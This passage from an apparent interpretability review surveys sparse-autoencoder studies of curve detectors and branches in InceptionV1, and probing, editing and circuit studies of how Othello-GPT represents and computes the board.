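Gorton checked whether each direction was a curve detector by repeating the 2020 test with drawn curves, measuring the direction's response, and making the same kind of circular plot. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in the 2020 plot by responding to curves at the missing orientations. She also looked at photographs from ten bands of activation between zero and the maximum, which guards against judging a direction only by its extremes.

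Some directions matched the known neurons, even though the autoencoder had no information about which neurons people had studied. This is evidence that the "curve detectors" were not arbitrary mixtures. If they had been, the autoencoder could have broken them up and returned no direction that responds like them.

There is less evidence for the new detectors than for the original ten. Gorton measured what activates them, but she did not trace how the weights produce them, reconstruct them by hand or remove them from the network to see what changes. She called her work a very early report and presented examples she thought were typical, but she did not test this systematically.

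### Neurons that split

Some of Gorton's examples show where the missing features had been. Neuron 359 in mixed3b is one of the "double curve" detectors that the 2020 researchers had proposed as a partial explanation for the gaps. Her autoencoder decomposed this neuron mainly into three directions, one for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both.

She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation fell for the double direction and rose for the two single curves. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. The same difficulty arises with the autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small.

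The 2020 researchers could not categorise neuron 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast, and edge patterns that tolerate small shifts in position. The earlier description of neuron 376 in mixed3b, as a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side, was accurate but covered two features. The autoencoder separated them into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both at the same orientation.

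### Branches, counted by direction

Gorton had trained on one branch at a time, which assumed that each feature stays within a branch. After first publishing her results, she trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found that this was wrong. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Some features had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread across several branches. The new curve detectors are still valid, but autoencoders trained on a single branch will miss features that span branches.

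The same experiment partly supported *Branch Specialization*. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch tended to be curve detectors, as the original count of neurons had suggested. In a preliminary look at mixed5b, near the end of the network, only a small fraction of features were very concentrated in that branch.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. His autoencoders had 16 directions for every neuron and set all but the 32 most active directions at each position to zero. This fixed the number of active directions, so he needed no penalty λ. He trained the autoencoders on whole layers, then calculated how much of each direction lay in each branch.

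In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch had features for complex geometric shapes, as Voss and her colleagues had predicted in 2021. In mixed4b, the same branch had features for animals in particular poses or in particular parts of the image, and in mixed4d and mixed4e it had features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were mostly in the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a chain of features through the 5×5 branches of three successive layers, from animals facing left or right, to animal faces, to dogs' legs and fluffy white fur. He suggests that the branches of neighbouring layers specialise in similar things.

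These examples fit the 2021 claim but test it only weakly. Bozoukov treats one mixed4c feature as specialised because about 40% of its norm, or length, comes from the 5×5 branch, but he does not give the figure for a feature spread evenly over the layer. In mixed3b, for example, the 5×5 branch has a fifth of the neurons. A feature with equal weight on every neuron would have 20% of its squared weight there, but its length within the branch would be √0.2, or about 45%, of its total length. A score of 40% could therefore mean strong specialisation or none, depending on the layer and the formula. He also sampled only the ten positions with the largest activations in each image, which probably favoured animals and other foreground objects over backgrounds.

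Researchers have done less work of this kind on image networks than on language models. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, described sparse autoencoders as still understudied in vision.

### Verdicts on the 2020 claims

| Claim | Outcome | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| The ten curve neurons detect curves | Confirmed | New unit: independently learned directions match them |
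| The ten neurons cover every orientation | Overturned | New unit: other directions respond in the gaps |
| Listing the neurons lists the features | Overturned | New unit: some features have no neuron of their own |
| Optimised images show what a neuron responds to | Narrowed | New baseline: photographs do as well or better |
| Related features gather in branches | Narrowed | New unit: many features cross branches |

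The third claim in the table was an assumption of the working method, and Olah and colleagues never stated it as a principle. A few well-supported counterexamples are enough to show that a catalogue of neurons leaves features out, but a survey of examples can't establish how many neurons are misleading. The human experiments don't establish this either, because they measured how well people predict neurons' responses.

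The claim that features are directions is harder to test with these tools. A sparse autoencoder can only describe activations as a sum of directions, so it will return directions even if the network uses features of another form. Its success with curves shows that directions describe curves well.

The claim that people can read algorithms from the weights has changed least, because none of these studies repeated the work on the curve circuit. Researchers could use directions to separate the connections that are combined in the weights between two polysemantic neurons. If *u* and *v* are directions in neighbouring layers and *W* is the matrix of weights between those layers, the connection between the directions is the number *u* *W* *v*ᵀ. Each pair of meanings would then have its own value, if the autoencoder has separated the meanings correctly.

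## Othello-GPT, 2022–2026: how the board is represented

Because researchers know the true board after every move, Othello-GPT allows a stricter test than InceptionV1 of the claim that features are directions.

### The case for a nonlinear record

Li and colleagues first had to rule out memorisation, because a network that had memorised its training games could rank legal moves first without keeping track of any discs. Othello has four legal opening moves, so they trained another copy of the network on 20 million games that never began with one of them, C5, and tested it on sequences it had never seen. It ranked an illegal move first only 0.02% of the time, too rarely for memory of whole games to explain, while an untrained network does so 93% of the time.

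They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, using the activations after each of the eight layers.

| Network and probe | Error at the best layer | Error at the worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, linear probe | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Trained, nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| Random weights, linear probe | 26.7% | 28.9% |
| Random weights, nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 26.4% |

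The two rows for random weights are a control for the possibility that a probe computes the board itself from traces of the moves. A network with random weights preserves some of those traces, but the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one on it. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation. It may not have done all of it, because a probe that added one small final step could produce the same four rows.

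These figures are for the model trained on random games. On the version trained on human games, the best nonlinear probe still got 9.4% of squares wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the record. They chose a square, decided what it should contain instead, and changed the activations *x* until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board:

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures the mismatch between the probe's answer and the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The next layer tended to undo the edit, so the researchers started at the fourth layer and repeated it at every later one. If the altered board allowed *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out.

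Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the edited network averaged 0.12 mistakes in its moves for the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 mistakes compared with 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses its board representation to choose moves, since it had to apply the rules to positions unlike any in its training.

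Linear probes had failed to recover the board, but edits made through the nonlinear probe changed the model's predicted moves as the rules required. Li and colleagues therefore concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

That conclusion worried Nanda, whose methods for reverse-engineering networks assume that features are directions. He suspected that the network represented something simpler linearly and that the probe computed the board from it, but he counted the successful edits as moderate evidence against this. He later learned that Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had already disagreed about the same question. Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

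### From black and white to mine and theirs

The clue came from neuron 1393 in layer 5. On odd-numbered moves, it seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves, to the reverse. Black normally plays the odd moves and White the even ones, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the current player's.

Nanda then trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves, still with black and white as labels. Each was nearly perfect on the kind of move it was trained on, and worked fairly well on the other kind once he swapped its black and white predictions. The two probes' directions were almost exact negatives of each other, so no single direction could identify "black" on all moves.

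Nanda spent about 20 hours on this work and acknowledged its weak points. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the model behaved oddly. He tested his edits in a handful of cases, and in some he had to adjust their strength or apply them at a different layer.

Nanda and colleagues followed it up more systematically on the same weights. They trained linear probes on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and tested them on 1,000 new games. The best layer gave these scores:

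| Probe | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Their linear probe for black and white was somewhat less accurate than Li's, which had reached almost 80%, but the difference is small compared with the effect of the labels.

Editing became simpler too. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction *d* for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

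*x* ← *x* + α*d*

On 1,000 test positions, this single addition left an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 for no edit and 0.12 for the nonlinear method, which made repeated adjustments through a more powerful probe. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 mistakes, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

### Colour as a product

A little algebra shows why the labels made such a difference. For any disc on the board, let *m* be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If +1 also stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

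colour = *m* × *t*

Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t*, each along its own direction. To tell black from white, a linear probe has to find weights *a* and *b* and a constant *c* for which the sum *am* + *bt* + *c* is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. There are four cases:

| Owner *m* | Turn *t* | Colour *m* × *t* | What the sum must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
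| +1 (player to move) | +1 (Black) | +1 (black) | *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 |
| −1 (opponent) | −1 (White) | +1 (black) | −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0 |
| +1 (player to move) | −1 (White) | −1 (white) | *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 |
| −1 (opponent) | +1 (Black) | −1 (white) | −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives 2*c* > 0, and adding the last two gives 2*c* < 0, so no weights can satisfy both, however much data the probe has. The probe can recover *m*, however, with *a* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0.

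One hidden layer is enough to get round the problem, because for values of +1 and −1

*m* × *t* = max(0, *m* + *t*) + max(0, −*m* − *t*) − 1

Li's nonlinear probe had a hidden layer of this kind of unit. Nanda guessed that the probe had learned to read the owner and the turn and combine them. If so, the probe itself performed the small final step that the random-weight control could not detect. His guess would also explain why the edits worked, since adjusting the activations until the probe's output changed could move them along the ownership direction.

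The algebra depends on the assumption that the network has no separate direction for colour. If it had one, a linear probe would have found it. The failure that Li and colleagues reported therefore shows that Othello-GPT has no accurate linear record of black and white.

The conclusion about these weights changed because the labels changed. The probe that succeeded was simpler than the nonlinear one behind the original conclusion, so a stronger tool doesn't explain the change. In hindsight, the relative labels "mine" and "theirs" suit the game better because a legal move must trap the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and with these labels the same rule applies to both players.

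Nanda and colleagues warned against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are what a person sees on the board. They also doubted that linearity is a property of a network alone. For example, a network that calculates gravity might have a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. An investigator who tested only for distance would get a misleading answer.

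### Whether the linear record is the one in use

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found the same pattern in a separately trained eight-layer model. Linear probes reached at most 75.8% accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, and 99.5% when classifying them as mine or yours. Representing the board relative to the player to move is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

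That work also shows that a probe can accurately read information the model does not use at that layer. Probes did about as well in the last two layers as anywhere, yet editing the board representation there had no effect on the next move. Edits mostly worked in the middle layers and early in the game. The proposed explanation is that the board representation is complete by the middle of the network, and the model has already used it before the last layers. A one-layer model also had linear information about the board, but editing it did not produce the right moves. An auditor with only the probe scores could not tell these cases apart.

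Another possibility is that the network keeps a second copy of the board that the known directions miss. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests this. A linear probe on the activations after layer 5 scored 99.4%. The researchers then removed the two directions that distinguish the three states of each square, and a new probe trained on what remained scored 33%. They concluded that the network keeps only one copy.

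The drop is large enough to make a second linear copy unlikely. But 33% is oddly low, because nearly half the squares are empty in an average position, and a probe that always answered "empty" would score higher. The new probe was also linear, so it could not have detected a copy in some other form, and the history of this model is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Shared parts for squares and colours

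An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so a linear probe learns 192 directions. Nothing in the probe's design connects the direction for "D3 is mine" with those for "D4 is mine" or "D3 is empty". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether these directions have common parts.

Their probe learns one vector **r**ₛ for each square *s* and one vector **f**꜀ for each state *c*, which they call a colour for short although the states are relative to the player. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a small matrix **B**, which is different for every position. The score for square *s* being in state *c* is

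score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀

To score "D3 is mine", the probe combines the vector for D3, the matrix for the current position and the vector for "mine". It uses the same "mine" vector for all 64 squares. This way of combining a square with its state is called a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in 1990 to explain how a network could store symbolic structures.

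With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the factored probe reached 99% accuracy. It did so with fewer parameters, the numbers a probe has to learn:

- linear probe: 192 × 512 = 98,304
- factored probe: (64 × 52) + (3 × 2) + (52 × 2 × 512) = 56,582

This comparison overstates the saving. Adding the same amount to all three scores for a square changes none of the probabilities, so a linear probe needs only two directions per square, as Nanda had pointed out. Across the 64 squares, that makes 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, so the factored probe saves about 14% rather than 42%.

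To check whether any compression would have done as well, Lee and colleagues compressed the trained linear probe using singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the directions that contribute most to the probe's weights. At about the same size as the factored probe, it scored only 85%, and it needed 50% more parameters to reach 99%. This supports the idea that squares and states are useful parts. However, they trained the factored probe in its compact form but compressed the linear probe only after training. A small linear probe trained from the start might have closed some of the gap.

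The learned square vectors are better evidence, because the probe was given no information about which squares are next to each other. Lee and colleagues found that, of the squares whose vectors were most similar to a given square's, roughly 60% were its neighbours on the board. They also found that the number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were.

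For comparison, they replaced Othello-GPT's activations with random codes for the same boards, and the figure fell to 24%. With boards coloured at random, it was 3%. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the boards that occur in play, but a good part comes from the network. Li and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2022, when they plotted their probes' weights and found a distorted grid.

For an intervention test, they edited one square at a time by replacing its contribution to **B**. If the square's state was *c* and they wanted *c′*, the change was

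Δ**B** = **r**ₛ(**f**꜀′ − **f**꜀)ᵀ

They converted this change back into a change in the activations, added it at every layer, and compared the network's moves with those legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the network made almost no mistakes, even when they altered several squares together. But adding the ordinary linear directions worked about as well. The test therefore shows that the factored description captures something the network uses, but gives no reason to prefer it to the plain list.

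Lee and colleagues could also rebuild the separately trained linear directions from the factored probe's parts. The match was nearly perfect when the square vectors had one dimension per square, but the factored probe can then simply store the linear probe in another form. With vectors of length 56 it cannot, and the match was still close. Their result describes how the directions relate to one another, and they explicitly do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and colours separately or multiplies them together.

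### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

How much a probe accuracy such as 75% shows depends on the baseline. Nanda and colleagues compared theirs with a probe on random weights, which scored 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would score higher than that, so a probe can beat this baseline while revealing very little.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two better reference points. The floor is how well someone could predict the answer from a simple summary of the input, without the computation in question. The ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from the whole input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and scores a probe by how much of it the probe covers:

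share of the gap = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple summary, 1 means it does as well as the full input allows, and a negative score means it does worse than the summary. Garg applied the method to several published probes, including some for truth and for the attributes of a chatbot's users.

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The hard part of working out the board is tracking which discs have been turned over, so Garg based the floor on a summary of the moves that leaves out this step. For each square, the summary records whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago, along with the move number and a few similar facts. If White plays on D3 and Black later turns that disc, the summary still records it as White's. Predictions from this summary were right on 80% of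 squares. Predictions from only the move number and the square's position were right on 62%.

Garg then trained new probes on the weights that Li and colleagues had released, using 1,000 games of random legal moves:

| Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

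The linear probe for absolute colour is less accurate than a summary of the game that never flips a disc. The linear probe for relative colour closes nearly all of the gap between that summary and perfect accuracy, so it must be reading a record that accounts for captures.

Garg set the floor using the best of several methods for predicting from the summary, including nonlinear ones, which may have given the floor an advantage over the probe. With linear methods throughout, the floor for absolute colour drops to 0.762, still above the probe's 0.745. Garg also gave a linear probe both the summary and the activations. The activations added nothing for black and white (−0.001), but added 0.180 for mine and theirs.

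The failed probe may have reached its score without even a record of who placed each disc. About 46% of the squares in Garg's sample were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 0.46 + 0.54/2, or 73%, close to the 74% or 75% that linear probes for black and white get in the later studies. Identifying empty squares is easy, because a played square never becomes empty again. On this reading, the linear black-and-white probe detects where the discs are but does little better than chance on their colour.

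The nonlinear probe's 45% probably reflects the amount of training data rather than a limit of nonlinear probes. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier work, and describes the probe results as lower bounds. Li's nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would cover roughly 90% of the gap above the same floor.

The floor also depends on what the summary leaves out. Adding a rough rule for guessing which discs have been flipped would raise the floor and leave a smaller gap to cover. Garg's method addresses only what a probe can read, so the evidence that the network uses the record still comes from the edits.

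### What remains of the earlier claims

| Claim | Outcome | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose moves | Confirmed | The whole claim, for the model trained on random games |
| The record has no simple linear form | Overturned by new labels | Black and white, as such, have no accurate linear record |
| The record is linear in "mine", "theirs" and "empty" | Confirmed by a new baseline and new interventions | The whole claim, including for discs that have changed hands |
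| Each square and state has its own direction | Refined by a new unit of analysis | The directions are accurate, but they share parts |

Li and colleagues' second claim was about the board record as a whole, and it was false. Some would call it narrowed instead, because Li and colleagues had tested only the labels black, white and empty, and were right about those. Their first claim ended up with stronger support. The edits behind it worked even though they had wrongly described what they were editing, and simpler edits later gave the same result.

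Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, take the linear representation of the board as established and ask whether the activations also show when a move breaks the rules. Their linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and, among illegal moves, distinguish those onto an occupied square from those that trap no discs.

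## Othello-GPT, 2024–2026: how the board is computed

Probes and edits had shown that Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose moves, but not how it builds that record from a list of moves or gets from the record to the legal moves. The term "world model" can suggest a claim about these steps too, for instance that the network has learned the rules of Othello and applies them. From 2024, researchers examined this stronger claim by studying the computation step by step.

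### Looking for the board without labels

A probe finds only the features it has labels for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. Researchers can test the autoencoder method on Othello-GPT because they already know 192 directions in the model, one for each possible state of each square, and can count how many an autoencoder recovers. If it misses known features in a board game, it may also miss important ones in a language model, where researchers have no such list to check against.

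The first such count, early in 2024, was discouragingly low. The researchers trained their own Othello network on 640,000 games, far fewer than Li's 20 million, and its top move was illegal about 5% of the time. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Linear probes scored above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state. Only nine of the autoencoder's 1,024 directions did, and all nine detected whether a square was empty, which requires no knowledge of captures. Changing the autoencoder and moving to earlier layers later raised the count to 33. Another group got very similar results from Li's original weights, which suggests that the weaker network wasn't the cause.

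Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, also used Li's weights. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on them, with up to 8,192 directions each, and looked only at positions just before White's move, so that "mine" always meant white. They introduced two scores, both of which use

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here precision *P* is the share of a detector's positive predictions that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of true cases that it detects. The first score, coverage, is the F1 of the single direction that best detects each fact, such as "D3 is mine", averaged over all facts. For the second score, reconstruction, the researchers labelled each direction with every fact it predicted with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games. They then rebuilt the boards of 1,000 other games by combining the labels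 of all active directions.

| Method and network | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, Othello-GPT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An autoencoder can do badly on coverage and still do well on reconstruction. Suppose a direction is active only when D3 and D4 both hold the current player's discs. It reliably indicates that D3 is "mine" when it is active, but it misses every position in which D3 is "mine" and D4 is not, so it is a poor detector for D3 alone. A few thousand such directions could together give almost the whole board, even if most squares had no clean direction of their own. Training encourages this because the penalty on total activity is lower when one direction represents a run of discs than when each disc has a separate direction.

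The coverage gap may also be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues later ran the same scoring code and noticed that it leaves out empty squares, so it scores only 128 facts but still divides by 192. This caps coverage for Othello at 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same divisor, the autoencoder achieved 78% of the maximum. The probes' 0.99 exceeds the cap, so it must have been calculated differently.

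The original finding therefore holds only in a narrower form. Autoencoders return few single-square features of the kind people expected, but they recover most of the information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues still took the remaining gap in reconstruction as a sign that autoencoders lose some of what the network represents. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), which compared autoencoders with linear probes on an Othello network, was more favourable. It concluded that autoencoders give better insight into features built from several parts, while linear probes mainly detect what is useful for classification.

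### A bag of rules

With eight layers and as many as 59 moves to account for, Othello-GPT has to build each board from half-finished versions of earlier boards. A transformer can't update the finished board after each move, as a person would, because attention heads in each layer can read from earlier positions only what the preceding layers have written there. The finished board for the previous move appears around the middle layers, too late for the early layers to use in computing the next one.

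Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is often, but not always, right. When they applied a linear probe after every layer, its prediction for a square often switched back and forth before settling, as it would if successive layers were adding the outputs of unreliable rules.

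Recording which squares are occupied is the easiest part, since the network only has to track whether each move has appeared. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion note, traces this to a few attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) that pass each move on to later positions. Tracking which player owns each square is harder because captures change it.

Another companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one square, C4, through one game. On the sixth move, the probe's reading for C4 was about evenly split between "mine" and "theirs" after layer 0, and correctly "theirs" after layer 1. To find the cause, the note measures how far each part of layer 1 pushed along the "C4 is mine" direction. The attention heads contributed +0.19 and the neurons −0.77.

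One neuron, L1N421 (number 421 in layer 1), supplied about 37% of the change. Its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" whenever it is active. About 60% of its activation came from the fact that a player had just moved to A4, the next square in the same line. The rule "if A4 was just played, push the squares next to it towards 'theirs'" therefore explains

0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 22%

of the change in the reading. Two other neurons that push squares near A4 in the same direction supplied much of the rest.

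The rule is sometimes wrong, because a move to A4 may capture discs along a different line. That happened in 13 of the 50 games in the note's sample. In six of them, B4 or C4 was still empty and L1N421 stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one held a disc of the player about to move. The neuron was active anyway and pushed the record the wrong way, and the reading was correct again by layer 4 at the latest. A more accurate statement of the rule is

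A4 just played **and** B4 occupied **and** C4 occupied → push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs"

In the check on B4, a layer 0 neuron, L0N377, becomes active if A4 is played before B4, and it inhibits L1N421. Three attention heads supply the information about B4. The note does not trace the matching check on C4.

In Othello, a capture also depends on who owns the discs in the line and whether the line ends in a disc of the player who moved. There is no sign that L1N421 responds to either factor. This makes it a good example of a heuristic, but the account covers only about a fifth of one change in one game, plus a pattern across 50 games. The network may build the rest of the board from many rules like this one, but this is only a conjecture in the note.

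Lin and colleagues had broader evidence for how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if it completes one of 15 to 18 line patterns for its square, and the whole board has 1,036 such patterns. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each correspond to a single move detected 75% of these patterns with an F1 above 0.99. But ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, and ablating those in the last layer raised it by 15%. The last layer's pattern neurons apparently lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because training on random games rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly.

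Lin and colleagues described their work as an interim report. They called the bag of heuristics their "best guess" and could not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found a mechanism that looks more general than L1N421. He studied the attention heads, whose attention patterns are nearly the same in every game. Most heads attend mainly to moves an even number of steps back or mainly to those an odd number back, and they give recent moves more weight. The split is useful because "mine" and "theirs" swap after every move, so the model has to reverse a colour copied from one move ago but not one copied from two moves ago.

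Maar proposed that the heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, with extra weight on positions where a move flipped the disc. In his example, the record after layer 0 had D3 as "theirs", which was correct but for the wrong reason. The heads in layer 1 changed it to "mine", apparently because a move three turns earlier had flipped the disc. A neuron in the same layer then detected that the latest move had captured D3 again and changed it back to "theirs".

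To test the idea, Maar reduced the activations to an average plus the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped", and fed only these to the heads. Across 64,000 games, the heads' output gave the same owner for 82% of occupied squares as it did with the full activations. Agreement reached 97% for some layers, positions and parts of the board. He regards the copying mechanism as a rough approximation of what the heads do.

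His account of how neurons flip discs failed when he tested it. Each rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. He matched neurons to rules by their average activations. Then, for each move, he kept the outputs of the neurons whose rule applied and replaced every other neuron's output with its average. If the neurons flipped discs by following these rules, the right discs should still have flipped. In most layers, the result was no better than when he replaced the output of every neuron. It improved only in later layers, where he had matched so many neurons to rules that a large number kept their original outputs.

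Maar called this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He added that he had tested only a very specific set of rules and might have a bug in his code. His rules were also stricter than the one attributed to L1N421, which ignores both the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end. A network full of neurons like L1N421 could therefore fail his test and still be a bag of heuristics. His result is evidence against exact flipping rules in single neurons, but much weaker evidence against approximate ones.

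### Half the neurons in one layer

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* replaced hand-picked examples with a survey. Singh, Wen and colleagues gave each neuron its own decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation by asking up to four yes-or-no questions in a row. The questions could draw on 320 facts: the state of each square (64 × 3), the latest move (64) and which discs it had flipped (64). They scored each tree by

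*R*² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (variance of the activation)

A perfect tree scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) had trees that scored above 0.7. Simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of a few facts, did worse.

The researchers then replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions. The network still chose legal moves with high accuracy, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or set each one's activation to its average. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

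A second experiment tested individual rules. For each square, the researchers chose two line patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They zeroed the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where the other pattern did.

| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares: target | Control | 48 outer squares: target | Control |
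|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons have the predicted effect, which is fairly specific to the pattern. But when the researchers zeroed every neuron they had linked to the pattern, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their probability, even on the outer squares, where the method worked best. They concluded that there are "other prediction mechanisms that we are missing".

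The trees account for only part of the computation. More than half the neurons in layer 5 fell short of the threshold, and a score of 0.7 still leaves 30% of a neuron's variance unexplained. A tree limited to four questions cannot capture a rule with five conditions. Each tree also describes a single neuron, so the trees miss rules that several neurons carry out together. They also leave out anything the attention heads do, including the copying that Maar described.

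The neurons that follow rules were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses the board to choose moves. The evidence for local rules is therefore much stronger for how Othello-GPT uses the board than for how it computes the board.

### Two openings, one board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested both of Li's models without looking inside them. They treated Othello as a finite automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. By their definition, a network has recovered the automaton if, after any sequence of moves, it accepts exactly the legal continuations. They counted a move as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%.

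They argued that checking the next move alone is too easy a test. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A network that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. Only continuations long enough to fill a column distinguish it from a network that tracks the board.

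Vafa and colleagues therefore used two tests. In the compression test, two openings lead to the same board, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. It fails if it accepts even one continuation after one opening but not the other. In the distinction test, two openings lead to different boards, and the network should accept a continuation that is legal on only one board only after the opening that leads to that board. Precision is the share of differences in the network's output that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that appear in its output.

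| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also swapped some of the network's moves for other legal ones mid-game. When they did this at random for 10% of moves, the championship model finished only 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game model. The random-game model did just as well when they always swapped in the legal move it had ranked lowest.

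The paper concludes that, in general, such models have far less coherent world models than standard tests suggest. For Othello, this applies only to the championship model. The random-game model, which almost all the other work here concerns, passed the paper's tests. Vafa and colleagues suggest that random data helps a network recover the structure of its domain. That may be true, but the random-game model also trained on about 180 times as many games, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the kind of data or the amount made the difference.

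Passing these tests is weak evidence of how the network works, because the definition concerns only its outputs, and a large enough collection of local rules could also pass. Garg found that the network's top move was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of those after a pass, when one player has no legal move and the other plays twice in a row. The list of moves does not mark passes, so the network has to compute whose turn it is from the board.

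### Detecting illegal moves

Small error rates also add up over a game. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues let the random-game model play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its own probabilities. It made at least one illegal move in 115 of them.

The researchers trained and tested their linear probes on legal games in which they had replaced one move with an illegal one. The probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe also had to identify the kind of violation, such as a move that would have been legal for the other player, and was right 78% of the time.

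They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations *z* after layer 5 travel from one move to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖

The researchers compared each step's length with the usual length at that point in legal games. Steps tended to be shorter than usual after an illegal move, so they compared the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it.

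| Detector | What it detects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Any illegal move | 0.94 |
| Step length, raw activations | Any illegal move | 0.68 |
| Step length, raw activations | Moves that trap no discs | 0.76 |
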